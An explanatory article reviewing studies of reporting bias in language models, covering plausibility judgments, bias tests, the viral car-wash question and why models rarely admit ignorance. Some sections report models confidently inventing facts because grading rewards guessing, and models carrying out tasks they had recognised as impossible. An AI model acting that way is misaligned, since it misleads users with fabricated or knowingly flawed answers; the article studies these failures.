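Reporting bias predicts this gap, because people can mention unusual events at a high enough rate to nearly cancel out their rarity. Suppose, with invented figures, that nannies tutor boys 50 times as often as boys tutor nannies, but that people are 40 times as likely to mention the odd case. Text would then contain only 1.25 mentions of the ordinary event for every mention of the odd one, which would give a model little basis for rating the ordinary event as more likely. Laptops, by contrast, never buy teachers, so there are no real cases to report, however newsworthy one would be, and such events appear in text only as fiction or wordplay.

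Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one possible explanation, but they did not count how often writers mention each event. Their results also fit a simpler explanation. Verbs restrict what can go with them, and a buyer has to be a person or an organisation. A model that has learned this about "bought" can reject the laptop as the buyer even if it has learned nothing about how often teachers buy things. This kind of rule doesn't help with the nanny and the boy, since either could tutor the other.

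One piece of evidence favours the simpler account. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside the models to tell possible events from impossible ones. It was almost perfect on new pairs of that kind but did poorly at telling likely events from unlikely ones, so models seem to represent the two distinctions differently. Both accounts could still be right, because a rule about verbs would explain why the impossible pairs are easy, while reporting bias could help explain why the unlikely ones remain hard.

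The models also did worse than people when each pair had the same human subject and verb but a different object, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". They averaged 0.89 on these pairs, against 0.99 for people. When the pair swapped two people, some mistakes were more basic, and at most two of the five models preferred "The principal scolded the child" to "The child scolded the principal". A child scolding a principal would make a better story, but nobody has shown that this is why the models failed.

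Size helped here as well. Among seven models that predict the next word, even the smallest did well on impossible events, and accuracy on unlikely ones rose steadily with size. But the largest, MPT, with 30 billion parameters, was still 11 percentage points behind people. PaLM, which did well on colours, was 18 times as large, so we can't tell from MPT's score whether larger models would catch up with people.

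### "CEO" and "female CEO"

As with bananas, writers describing people add a word for the unexpected case. Linguists call the version with the extra word marked and the plain version unmarked. *Reevaluating Bias Detection in Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that writers commonly use "CEO" for a man but "female CEO" for a woman.

Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025), in *Introducing MARB*, measured how often racial and ethnic terms describe people in 20 billion words of online news. "Black" described 1.6% of the mentions of "woman", and "white" described 0.5%, although white people far outnumber Black people in the United States, where most of the text came from. Across six racial and ethnic groups, those with larger populations in census figures tended to get more mentions (a rank correlation of 0.67), but the rates were nowhere near proportional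 to population. The rates also differed by gender. "Asian woman" was nearly three times as common, relative to all mentions of women, as "Asian man" was relative to all mentions of men.

To see whether models reproduce this, they took 28,500 sentences from the web containing "a person", "a woman" or "a man" and added descriptions. For example, "I was talking to a woman" became "I was talking to a trans woman" and "I was talking to a cis woman". They then measured how much each addition changed the sentence's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on race, and the newer Mistral, Llama and Gemma on sexuality and gender identity. They report signs of reporting bias similar to those in the news text. The effect was stronger in sentences about women and particularly striking for Asian women.

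It is debatable whether this counts as an error. A model that predicts "Black woman" more readily than "white woman" accurately predicts what journalists write. Treating those predictions as an estimate of the population would be an error. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez also worry that repeatedly pointing out how people differ from a supposed norm can make them seem strange.

The same habit can mislead tests for social bias. A common test inserts the names of different groups into a sentence and checks whether the model treats each version alike. Kohankhaki and colleagues did this with models from the RoBERTa, OPT and Llama 2 families, which they had trained further to classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative. One of the neutral sentences defined a cartoonist as a person who specialises in drawing cartoons or comics, and they put a different ethnic label before "cartoonist" in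 each version.

For each group, they calculated how often a model wrongly called a sentence negative and subtracted the average for all groups. A fair model would have no gap between the two. On their main set of sentences, most of the models had a gap clearly above zero for sentences with the label "white" or "Caucasian". Taken at face value, this would mean the models were prejudiced against white people.

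Kohankhaki and colleagues think the test is at fault. Much English training text comes from places where white people are the majority, so writers rarely say that a cartoonist is white. A sentence that does say so is unusual, and the model may misread it as a result. They did not test this directly. Unusual wording should cause more mistakes, but that alone does not explain why the mistakes would lean towards the negative. Perhaps writers tend to specify that someone is white when the subject is racial conflict, in which case the model would have learned a real association between the word and unhappy topics.

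"A white cartoonist" and "a Black cartoonist" differ in more than the race they name, because readers and models have encountered the two descriptions in different settings. It would help to compare each with plain "a cartoonist", the kind of baseline Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez recommend. Without it, a tester may mistake an effect of the label for a judgement about the group, which could either exaggerate a real prejudice or hide one.

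### Counting what a model has read

In all of these tests, the researchers could not count the words in the models' own training text, so they compared the models with books, news or web counts instead. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) avoided this problem in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* by using OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. They indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of it, which took 16 computers seven days.

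To study fame, they drew 5,000 names at random from each of five categories: people, places, organisations, works of art and products. In each category they kept the 200 names that occurred most often in the training text and the 200 that occurred least often, 2,000 in all. As an outside measure of popularity, they counted visits to each subject's Wikipedia page between July 2015 and the end of 2024. They then had two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, choose the more popular of two names, and worked out a ranking from the answers.

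| Rank correlation with mentions in the training text | All names | 200 most mentioned | 200 least mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia visits | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| OLMo, 32 billion | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The larger model's judgements followed the training text more closely than the smaller one's. The effect was stronger when the researchers asked for a score from 0 to 1,000 instead of a comparison, with the correlation rising from 0.61 to 0.75. In the colour test, by contrast, the largest models had begun to move away from the text. Scale may therefore affect different kinds of knowledge differently. General statements in the text can correct the misleading phrases about colour, but a model may have little evidence of fame except how often a name comes up.

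Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow the training text more closely than they follow real popularity. Their figures do not quite establish this, because they report how well the models' rankings and the Wikipedia visits each agree with the training text, but not how well the rankings agree with the visits. The correlations for all names are also inflated, because the sample combines very common names with very rare ones and leaves out the middle. Almost any sensible measure would rank the common names above the rare ones. Within each group, the agreement is much weaker.

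Fame is also an easy test of reporting bias, because being mentioned often is part of being famous. A model that judges fame by counting mentions will usually be right, but the same method would give badly wrong answers about crashes or causes of death. Mozafari and colleagues plan to extend their work to events. Because OLMo's training text is open, researchers could test this directly by counting its mentions of plane crashes and motorcycle crashes, comparing the counts with official figures, and asking the model which kind of crash happens more often.

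## Can models apply facts that writers leave unsaid?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk, and the question spread across social media. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. That requirement is an unstated prerequisite, a condition that a plan depends on but nobody mentions because everyone assumes it.

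Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a larger test by Opper, an AI start-up, which gave each model the question with no other instructions and required it to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. A Japanese report from Mynavi News, *50ｍ先の洗車場、歩くべきか、運転すべきか* (2026), gives the results. Only 11 of the 53 models chose driving the first time, and only five did so in all ten repeats: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. In a separate survey of 10,000 people, 71.5% chose driving, a much better result than most of the models achieved. The rest got it wrong or weren't paying attention.

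IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that some people blamed the question for leaving out information. It does omit the car's location, but a reader can work out that the car must be at home, because its owner couldn't drive it to the car wash if it were already there.

### Is reporting bias to blame?

People often write about walking short distances but have little reason to write that a car must be at the car wash. A model trained on such text might therefore connect 50 metres with walking and overlook the car. The blogger chorrocks asserts in *The Carwash Test, Part II* that training text overwhelmingly associates short distances with walking, but doesn't count how often. The link between this failure and reporting bias is therefore a hypothesis.

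Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, offers other explanations. He points out that a model may never have seen this kind of question, and he says that the models that fail are typically small or have their reasoning mode switched off.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that models lack the fact because writers leave it out. The weaker form is that models have learned the fact from indirect evidence, such as stories about people sitting in their cars while the brushes turn, but the distance influences the answer more.

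One small experiment counts against the strong form. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with the distance changed to 100 metres, and it never recommended driving. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo acknowledges that this follow-up is a leading question, but the model still had to work out for itself where the car has to be, so it probably had the knowledge and had failed to apply it.

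### How far would a model walk to a car wash?

If a model has the fact, how much does the fact affect its answer? Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured this by varying the distance. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so they could read off the exact probabilities of the two answers. Their score was:

$$s = \log p(\text{WALK}) - \log p(\text{DRIVE})$$

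The score is positive when the model gives more probability to walking and negative when it gives more to driving. The researchers calculated it for trips to a car wash and a coffee shop, each at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. For the coffee shop, the sensible answer changes from walking to driving as the distance grows. For the car wash, it is always driving, so if the prerequisite fully controlled the model's answer, the score would be negative at every distance and the curve would be flat.

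Each model's score for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as its score for coffee (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97), but started lower. The table shows four of the seven models.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | First distance at which it would drive for coffee | First distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
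| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

For Qwen3-32B, a score of +8.4 means that walking for coffee was about 4,400 times as probable as driving. For a car wash one kilometre away, walking was still about 130 times as probable, so the prerequisite had a large effect but not nearly large enough to change the answer. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in questions about filling a tank and replacing a flat tyre. Across all three situations, the six models that failed the car wash question answered only 9 of 108 prompts correctly.

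GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash question right in all six wordings. It only slightly favoured walking even for a coffee 10 metres away, so the prerequisite that the car be at the car wash needed only a modest effect to make it choose driving. Li and colleagues conclude that the prerequisite shifts the decision in every model but does not determine it.

Requiring a flat curve is a strict test, because even someone who knows that the car has to be there has more reason to drive when the distance is longer. At 10 metres, GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer for both coffee and the car wash, which is all a user would need. But this success did not extend to the tyre question, where the prerequisite lowered its score by an average of only 0.5 and the model favoured walking at 10 metres.

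These scores also reflect only immediate answers, because the models had to choose a word without writing out any reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking for coffee even at 100 kilometres, but it might not give that answer if it could reason first.

### Taking the prerequisite away

A model can also answer "drive" for a bad reason. In Opper's test, two models from Perplexity, Sonar and Sonar Pro, answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them harms the environment. A model that recommended driving for every trip would also pass. A tester could catch such a model by asking about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require bringing the car.

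Li and colleagues built 100 minimal pairs on this principle, each made of two prompts that differ in one small detail that changes the correct answer. In one pair, the only difference is that a couch becomes a lamp, which is light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version and the change reversed that action. Ten models then answered every prompt seven times.

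The measure they used is selectivity:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

- $p_A$ is how often the model chooses the action that the prerequisite calls for, such as driving, when the prerequisite applies.
- $p_R$ is how often it chooses the same action after the prerequisite has gone.

Selectivity is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that always drives ($p_A = 1$ and $p_R = 1$) or always walks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a $p_A$ of 1.00 and a $p_R$ of 0.18, for a selectivity of 0.82. It never missed a prerequisite, but in 18% of trials it acted on one that no longer applied. The last column of the table covers only the scenarios most like the car wash, in which something has to be at the destination.

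| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | $p_A$, car-wash type only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
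| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

The models' selectivity ranged from 0.41 to 0.88. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 0.88, scored higher than the human raters, who scored 0.87. The human score is probably too high, because the pairs were chosen using the same people's ratings.

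All ten models acted on absent prerequisites more often than they missed real ones. A test made up only of questions like the original would not detect the more common error. It would rank Claude Opus 4.6 first, although the model came fourth on the paired scores. GPT-OSS-120B, the model that got the car wash question right in every wording, recognised the prerequisite in only 48% of trials on the car-wash type. The two tests had different formats, but a correct answer to the car wash question was a poor guide to how the model would do on similar ones.

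Selectivity weights the two errors equally, but one is often worse than the other. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, while walking to have your car washed wastes the trip. A person who mainly wants to avoid failed plans might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to DeepSeek R1, even though Opus has slightly lower selectivity.

Grading can also go wrong. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of the answers, and it agreed with the researchers' scoring program every time when it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response. When they also described the prerequisite from the original version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the altered versions as wrong, because it was enforcing a condition that no longer applied.

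### Which prerequisites do models miss?

If reporting bias causes these failures, models should do worst on prerequisites that people seldom write down. Li and colleagues sorted their scenarios into five kinds. The figures are averages of $p_A$ over the ten models:

- **Presence** (the car must be at the car wash): 0.73.
- **Capability** (a person on foot can't carry a sofa): 0.92.
- **Validity** (a car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive): above 0.99.
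- **Scope** (a petrol station may not repair tyres): above 0.99.
- **Procedure** (the shop is closed): above 0.99.

This order is roughly what the hypothesis predicts. Shops post their opening hours and list their services, and drivers' manuals warn about flat tyres, but hardly anyone writes that a car must be present to be washed. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time.

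Li and colleagues did not count how often text states each kind of prerequisite, though, and the models may have failed mainly because of cues like "only 50 metres" rather than because people rarely mention the car. Only 16 of the 100 scenarios are about presence, and the researchers paired presence only with cues about short distance or speed. In a broader set of 500 questions that they gave to 14 models, short distance was the most misleading kind of cue.

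Reporting bias also doesn't explain why models act on prerequisites that are absent. A model that hadn't learned unstated facts couldn't apply them where they don't belong. Post-training that rewards cautious advice might produce this error, but the experiment didn't test its cause.

Li and colleagues also wrote the prerequisite into the question, for instance by adding that the couch was far too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. Adding an irrelevant clause of similar length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference. Models can evidently use these facts when they are stated, but the result doesn't show whether the extra clause supplied a missing fact or prompted the models to use one they had already learned.

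### Knowing that a funnel has a hole

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examines more directly whether models already have the missing facts. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 questions in Chinese about tasks that cannot work. In one, a landscaper needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand by hand in a funnel. The question is how many trips the job will take, given the size of the funnel's openings, the worker's walking pace and the price per trip. The sand would run out of the funnel, so the model should point that out instead of calculating an answer.

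Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%, with MiniMax-M2.7 last at 8.8%. The table's averages over all 12 models are further calculations from the published results.

| Type of trap | Example | Average of 12 models | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | Carrying sand in a funnel | 22% | 30% | 53% |
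| Wrong environment | Using a compass in a strong magnetic field | 23% | 46% | 39% |
| Time or biology | Studying to raise the mark of a past exam | 31% | 63% | 43% |
| Broken rule | Paying a supermarket with game tokens | 31% | 63% | 46% |

These rates do not estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected the questions for their difficulty. They tested drafts on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model identified the problem too easily, another model rewrote the question to hide it better. The researchers kept questions that made a model fail. The scoring is also strict. A response counts as a failure if it identifies the problem only after starting the calculation, or identifies it early but does the calculation anyway.

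Results for the different types of trap give mixed evidence about reporting bias. People write about what counts as money but seldom mention that a funnel cannot hold sand, and most models did worse on the funnel type. However, people have just as little reason to write that studying tomorrow cannot change last week's exam, and models did as well on that type as on broken rules. GPT-5.5 did best on missing prerequisites, the reverse of the general pattern.

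Wu and colleagues then took the questions where a model had noticed the problem but gone along with the task, and asked them again in three ways, using Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1. The most revealing version left out the story and the numbers and asked only whether a one-sentence statement of the physical fact was realistic. The models answered this version satisfactorily in 90% to 97% of cases. The researchers conclude that the task suppresses knowledge that the models have.

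That is plausible, but this test supports it less than it seems to. The replies came from cases where the model had already shown it knew something was wrong, so it's unsurprising that it could say so again. The short question also states the fact the model has to judge. The test can't show whether models had the knowledge in cases where they never noticed a problem.

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues reran the full benchmark on two models with an instruction to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions could do the job. GLM-5.1's avoidance rate rose from 26% to 57%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13% to 43%. The instruction didn't mention funnels or compasses, so the models must have supplied the facts about them themselves. This suggests that for roughly 30% of the questions, the models probably had the knowledge but hadn't applied it. The remaining failures could come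 from missing knowledge, or from knowledge that a single instruction wasn't enough to bring out.

Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 went along with the task in 86% of the cases where it had recognised the trap. This figure excludes replies in which it recognised the trap and refused, and including them lowers the share to around 60%, which is still high. This may be a different kind of failure, since the model has the fact and a chance to use it. One possible cause is post-training that rewards giving users what they ask for.

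### Prompts that work, until they don't

If models have the knowledge, a better prompt might be enough to get them to use it. Jo tested several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials of each. One gave the model facts about the user, including that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway, and raised the success rate from 0% to 30%. Another added no facts about the car but asked the model to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, and raised the rate to 85%.

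The line about the task seems to have made the difference. In all 17 successful answers, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash or something similar. In the three failures, it described it in terms of the person. Once the model had written that the car needed to get there, the prerequisite was stated, and the model's later words followed from it.

The same method did far worse in a realistic setting. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found that it worked in 100 out of 100 trials on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jo then tested it inside more than 60 lines of instructions for a product that coaches people for job interviews. The model chose driving in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

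Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which make the model more likely to answer before it reasons. In one trial outside the main experiment, the model began with "Short answer: Walk" and then worked out that the car had to be there. But this can't be the full explanation, because in the condition with no correct answers, none of the 20 replies mentioned the prerequisite, even after the answer. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and keep its answers short, and Jo didn't test these instructions separately. Both studies used a single question and models from one company.

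Neither Jo nor Wu and colleagues checked whether their prompts made models infer prerequisites that weren't there. Li and colleagues did, by testing three general prompts on four models, again with the 100 pairs. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into steps. Selectivity reliably improved in only one of the 12 combinations, with a gain of 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 broke the goal into steps.

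On the broader set of 500 questions, listing the conditions raised the share that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten trials from 66% to 75%. But on the pairs, it lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by 0.04, because the model became more likely to act on conditions that didn't apply. A fourth prompt, an instruction to imagine that the most important object or place in the question was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53 but barely changed its accuracy on the original versions.

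Li and colleagues tested the models as they stood in July 2026, and neither their study nor SaliTrap covers models released since. Newer models may do better on the car wash question simply because its answer is now widely available on the web. The question has given writers a reason to state that the car must be at the car wash, but they mostly state it about this one example, in which the car wash is 50 metres away.

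## Why do models seldom say "I don't know"?

A model that lacks a fact could avoid an error by saying that it doesn't know. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

The model was allowed not to answer, and its three different dates suggest that it had no particular date stored. It may have guessed because people seldom write down that they don't know something, so models see few examples of it. Training itself may also produce guesses, if pretraining leads a model to make up details it can't know and later grading rewards it for doing so. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. Developers could add the missing examples to the training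 text, but that may not help much if a guess still scores better than "I don't know".

### What people write when they don't know

When someone asks a question on a forum, the people who can answer it reply, and the others move on. An encyclopedia editor who can't find a person's birthday usually leaves it out. People are therefore much less likely to report not knowing something than knowing it, so questions in text are usually followed by answers.

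Even when "I don't know" appears in training text, it describes the writer's knowledge rather than the model's. A doctor in 1820 might have written that he did not know what caused cholera, but a model may have learned the cause from thousands of later pages. The doctor's letter can teach the model when people use the phrase, but not where the model's own knowledge has gaps. Counting how often such admissions follow factual questions in an open training corpus, such as OLMo's, would show how rare they are, but would not resolve this mismatch between the writer's knowledge and the model's.

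*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) examined a model trained on text that contains many phrases like "I don't know". The model had 318 million parameters and was trained on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. Writers of Classical Chinese often professed ignorance out of courtesy. A minister might tell the emperor "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. The model had no post-training, so it could learn to admit ignorance only by predicting text.

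The researchers first checked whether the model responded differently to real and invented history. They wrote 92 short passages of each of three kinds and measured the model's perplexity on them (higher means worse prediction):

- **Real events**, such as a general marching out on a known campaign: 31.3.
- **Invented events**, such as an order to conquer the Arab Empire: 74.7.
- **Real events with an invented detail**, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying: 132.8.

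Chen and colleagues conclude that the model encodes historical facts and in some sense detects when a passage departs from them. This goes slightly beyond the evidence. The phrase about the general's march occurs 40 times in the corpus and the one about conquering the Arab Empire never occurs, so the model may simply have predicted unfamiliar wording less well. Still, a model could in principle use this difference in predictability to decide when to hedge.

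The model expressed uncertainty less often when the kind of question was unfamiliar. Researchers generated 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt and found phrases expressing uncertainty in 8.3% of continuations for familiar kinds of question, but only 3.5% for unfamiliar ones, such as questions about modern technology. When asked what Bitcoin was, the model wrote about the ritual use of jade at court. This is probably because the courteous formulas for expressing uncertainty belong to a familiar style of question and answer, and the model had no such pattern to follow for Bitcoin.

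For comparison, the researchers tested GPT-2 in English and the rinna models in Japanese, neither of which had post-training.

| Model | Training text | Questions | Hedging on familiar questions | Hedging on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese model | Histories, classics, poems, sutras | – | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2, four sizes | Web pages linked from Reddit | 30 | 2.7–5.7% | 3.7–4.7% |
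| rinna, three sizes | Japanese Wikipedia and web text | 10 | 0–0.7% | 0–0.7% |

The largest GPT-2 model continued the words "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people". None of the eight models tested hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model hedges, and that a model must be explicitly trained to say "I don't know" when appropriate.

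The experiment is too small to support the word "entirely". The Japanese models answered only five familiar and five unfamiliar questions. Each language had its own list of hedging phrases, so the rates are not strictly comparable across languages. The Chinese difference comes from seven snapshots of a single training run, and Chen and colleagues call it suggestive. No model had more than 1.6 billion adjustable numbers, and in the colour test, results from models of that size did not hold for much larger ones. Still, the study gives a concrete example of how a model can learn phrases that express ignorance without learning when they apply to itself.

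### Why error-free text would still produce errors

Suppose that developers could remove every false statement from the training text and add many honest admissions of ignorance. According to Kalai and colleagues, a base model would still make things up. Their proof connects writing to an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. It works like this:

1. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. The training text contains only valid ones.
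2. Set up a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and the other half are errors chosen at random. The task is to say which are valid.
3. Use the language model to take this test. It labels a text valid if it gives the text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors.
4. Use its mistakes on the test to calculate a minimum for how often it will write something false.

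The result is:

$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items it mislabels on the test (the letters stand for "is it valid").
- $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because there are far more ways to be wrong than right.
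- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the model and the training distribution in the total probability they give to the texts that the model labels valid.

A model can fail the test in two ways. It may give a false text enough probability to pass as valid, and then it will also write that text fairly often. Or it may give a true text too little probability to pass. If the model is calibrated, the total probability it gives to texts below the threshold matches their share of real writing. But most of those texts are false, so most of that probability goes to false ones.

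Suppose, for example, that the corpus never mentions Kalai's birthday and that the model can't decline to answer. The model has no reason to prefer any date, so it gives each of the 365 a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date false. It correctly rejects the 364 wrong dates but also rejects the true one, which makes up half the test, so its error rate on the test is one half. The formula then gives a minimum rate of wrong answers of 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks dates this way will be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

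The formula allows for models that never make things up, so Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations, their term for plausible falsehoods, are inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise declined would have none, though it would predict text poorly. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would also make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large, because writers usually do answer. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, for the reason given earlier about calibration.

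### Facts that appear only once

The 2025 paper uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how many facts a model will have to guess. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model could memorise the facts that appear only once, but their number indicates how many others are missing from the corpus. Alan Turing devised the method for estimating how likely the next observation is to be something new. If a fifth of the birds someone records on a long walk belong to species recorded only once, about a fifth of the next sightings will probably be of species not yet recorded. Likewise, if many birthdays appear only once in a corpus, users will probably ask about many others that don't appear in it.

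The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, has some extra terms:

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. The second term uses the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. For a perfectly calibrated model and an $\text{sr}$ of 20%, the minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion examples. With a million examples, it falls to about 8% because the third term is larger. The rule that 20% of facts seen once means 20% errors is therefore an approximation for very large corpora.

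The bound allows for training text that contains admissions of ignorance. Suppose, with invented figures, that writers answer 80% of questions about birthdays and say they don't know in the other 20%. A calibrated model would then guess about 80% of the time when asked about an unfamiliar name. Adding more admissions to the text would lower that share, so a shortage of them can make guessing more common. But unless something in the question indicated which birthdays were missing from the corpus, the model would only be copying how often writers decline to answer, and its admissions would not depend on what it knew.

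The theory also simplifies a good deal by treating each fact as random, with one correct answer and one way to write it. It explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear in the text many times, but it doesn't explain every invented answer. A published paper usually appears in several places, including its author's web page and other papers' reference lists, yet false references were among the best-known hallucinations. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that these errors may come from how neural networks store such details. The bound gives a minimum for errors from missing facts, and other causes can add to it.

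### Why a guess scores better

All of this concerns base models. Post-training could teach a model to decline when it lacks the information to answer, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model that is only 10% sure of a date will score 0.1 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it says it doesn't know. Under this rule, guessing never scores lower than declining to answer, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks examined in the 2025 paper gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that this answer may earn less than a fair one containing made-up details.

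On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. But its accuracy was slightly lower, so a ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first.

Some school exams have dealt with this by deducting points for wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models and stating the deduction in the question. If a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above a threshold $t$, a wrong answer must cost

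$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, while a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For a threshold of 75%, the cost is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version prints 2 for this case, which doesn't fit its own formula.) A model with probability $p$ of being right can then expect to score $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$, which is above zero only if $p$ is more than 0.75.

| Chance of being right | No deduction | Deduct 1 (threshold 50%) | Deduct 3 (threshold 75%) | Deduct 9 (threshold 90%) |
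|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

The table gives the expected score from answering. A model would do better to say "I don't know" wherever that score is negative, which it never is in the column with no deduction.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much grading contributes to the errors of finished models. Developers don't necessarily train on benchmark scores directly, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the scores still guide the choice of data, methods and models throughout development. That is plausible, but they did not run the obvious test of training the same model under two scoring rules and comparing the results.

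Human judgements may also discourage models from expressing doubt. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and others, which found that the preference data used in post-training is biased against hedged answers. A model trained on such data could learn to sound certain even if no benchmark had rewarded it for guessing.

### Uncertain inside, certain in words

Grading can explain why a model seldom says "I don't know" only if the model has some usable sign that it might be wrong. There is good evidence that many models have one, at least in their probabilities. GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, but that doesn't necessarily mean the later training destroyed this sign.

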